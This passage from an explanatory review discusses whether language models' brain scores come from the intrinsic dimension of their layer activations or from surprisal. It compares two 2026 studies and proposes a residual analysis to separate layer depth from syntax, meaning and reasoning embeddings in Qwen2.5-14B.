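A different explanation for brain scores is the geometry of each layer's activations. The activations lie on a curved surface, and their intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which they vary along it. A coiled wire, for instance, takes up three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of one. In language models, the intrinsic dimension usually peaks in the middle layers.

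*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) compares intrinsic dimension with surprisal, which measures how badly one can predict the next word from a layer. The study used fMRI recordings of three people and the podcast ECoG recordings that He and colleagues used. Across the layers of six language models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. The correlation between surprisal and brain score was −0.63 for fMRI and −0.31 for ECoG, where a strong relation would give a value near −1. The last layer always predicted the next word best, but the layers that predicted the brain recordings best were 40% to 70% of the way through the model.

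Cheng and colleagues regard a layer's high intrinsic dimension as a sign that it has built many abstract features. They argue that models and brains resemble each other because both build such features, not because dimension itself matters to the brain. In further experiments, they trained models directly to predict brain recordings, which increased both the intrinsic dimension and the amount of semantic information in the activations.

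Another 2026 study disagrees. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* used recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, and found that neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension reproduced how brain scores change from layer to layer. It suggests that the scores may mainly reflect stable correspondences in word meaning, and concludes that they reveal less about shared computations than researchers had assumed.

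If Cheng and colleagues are right, differences between the residual embeddings could come from depth instead of linguistic content. The syntax embedding comes from a layer 13% of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, the meaning embedding from 42% and the reasoning embedding from 63%, so depth and category always change together. One could separate them by subtracting from layer 40's activations the part that layer 30 predicts. Probe accuracy for reasoning has levelled off by layer 30, so this new residual should contain little information about reasoning. If its predictions, like those of the reasoning embedding, peaked about 362 milliseconds after word onset and worked for the same visual electrodes, the timing and location would be properties of deep layers in general, and "reasoning" would be the wrong name for what the electrodes pick up.
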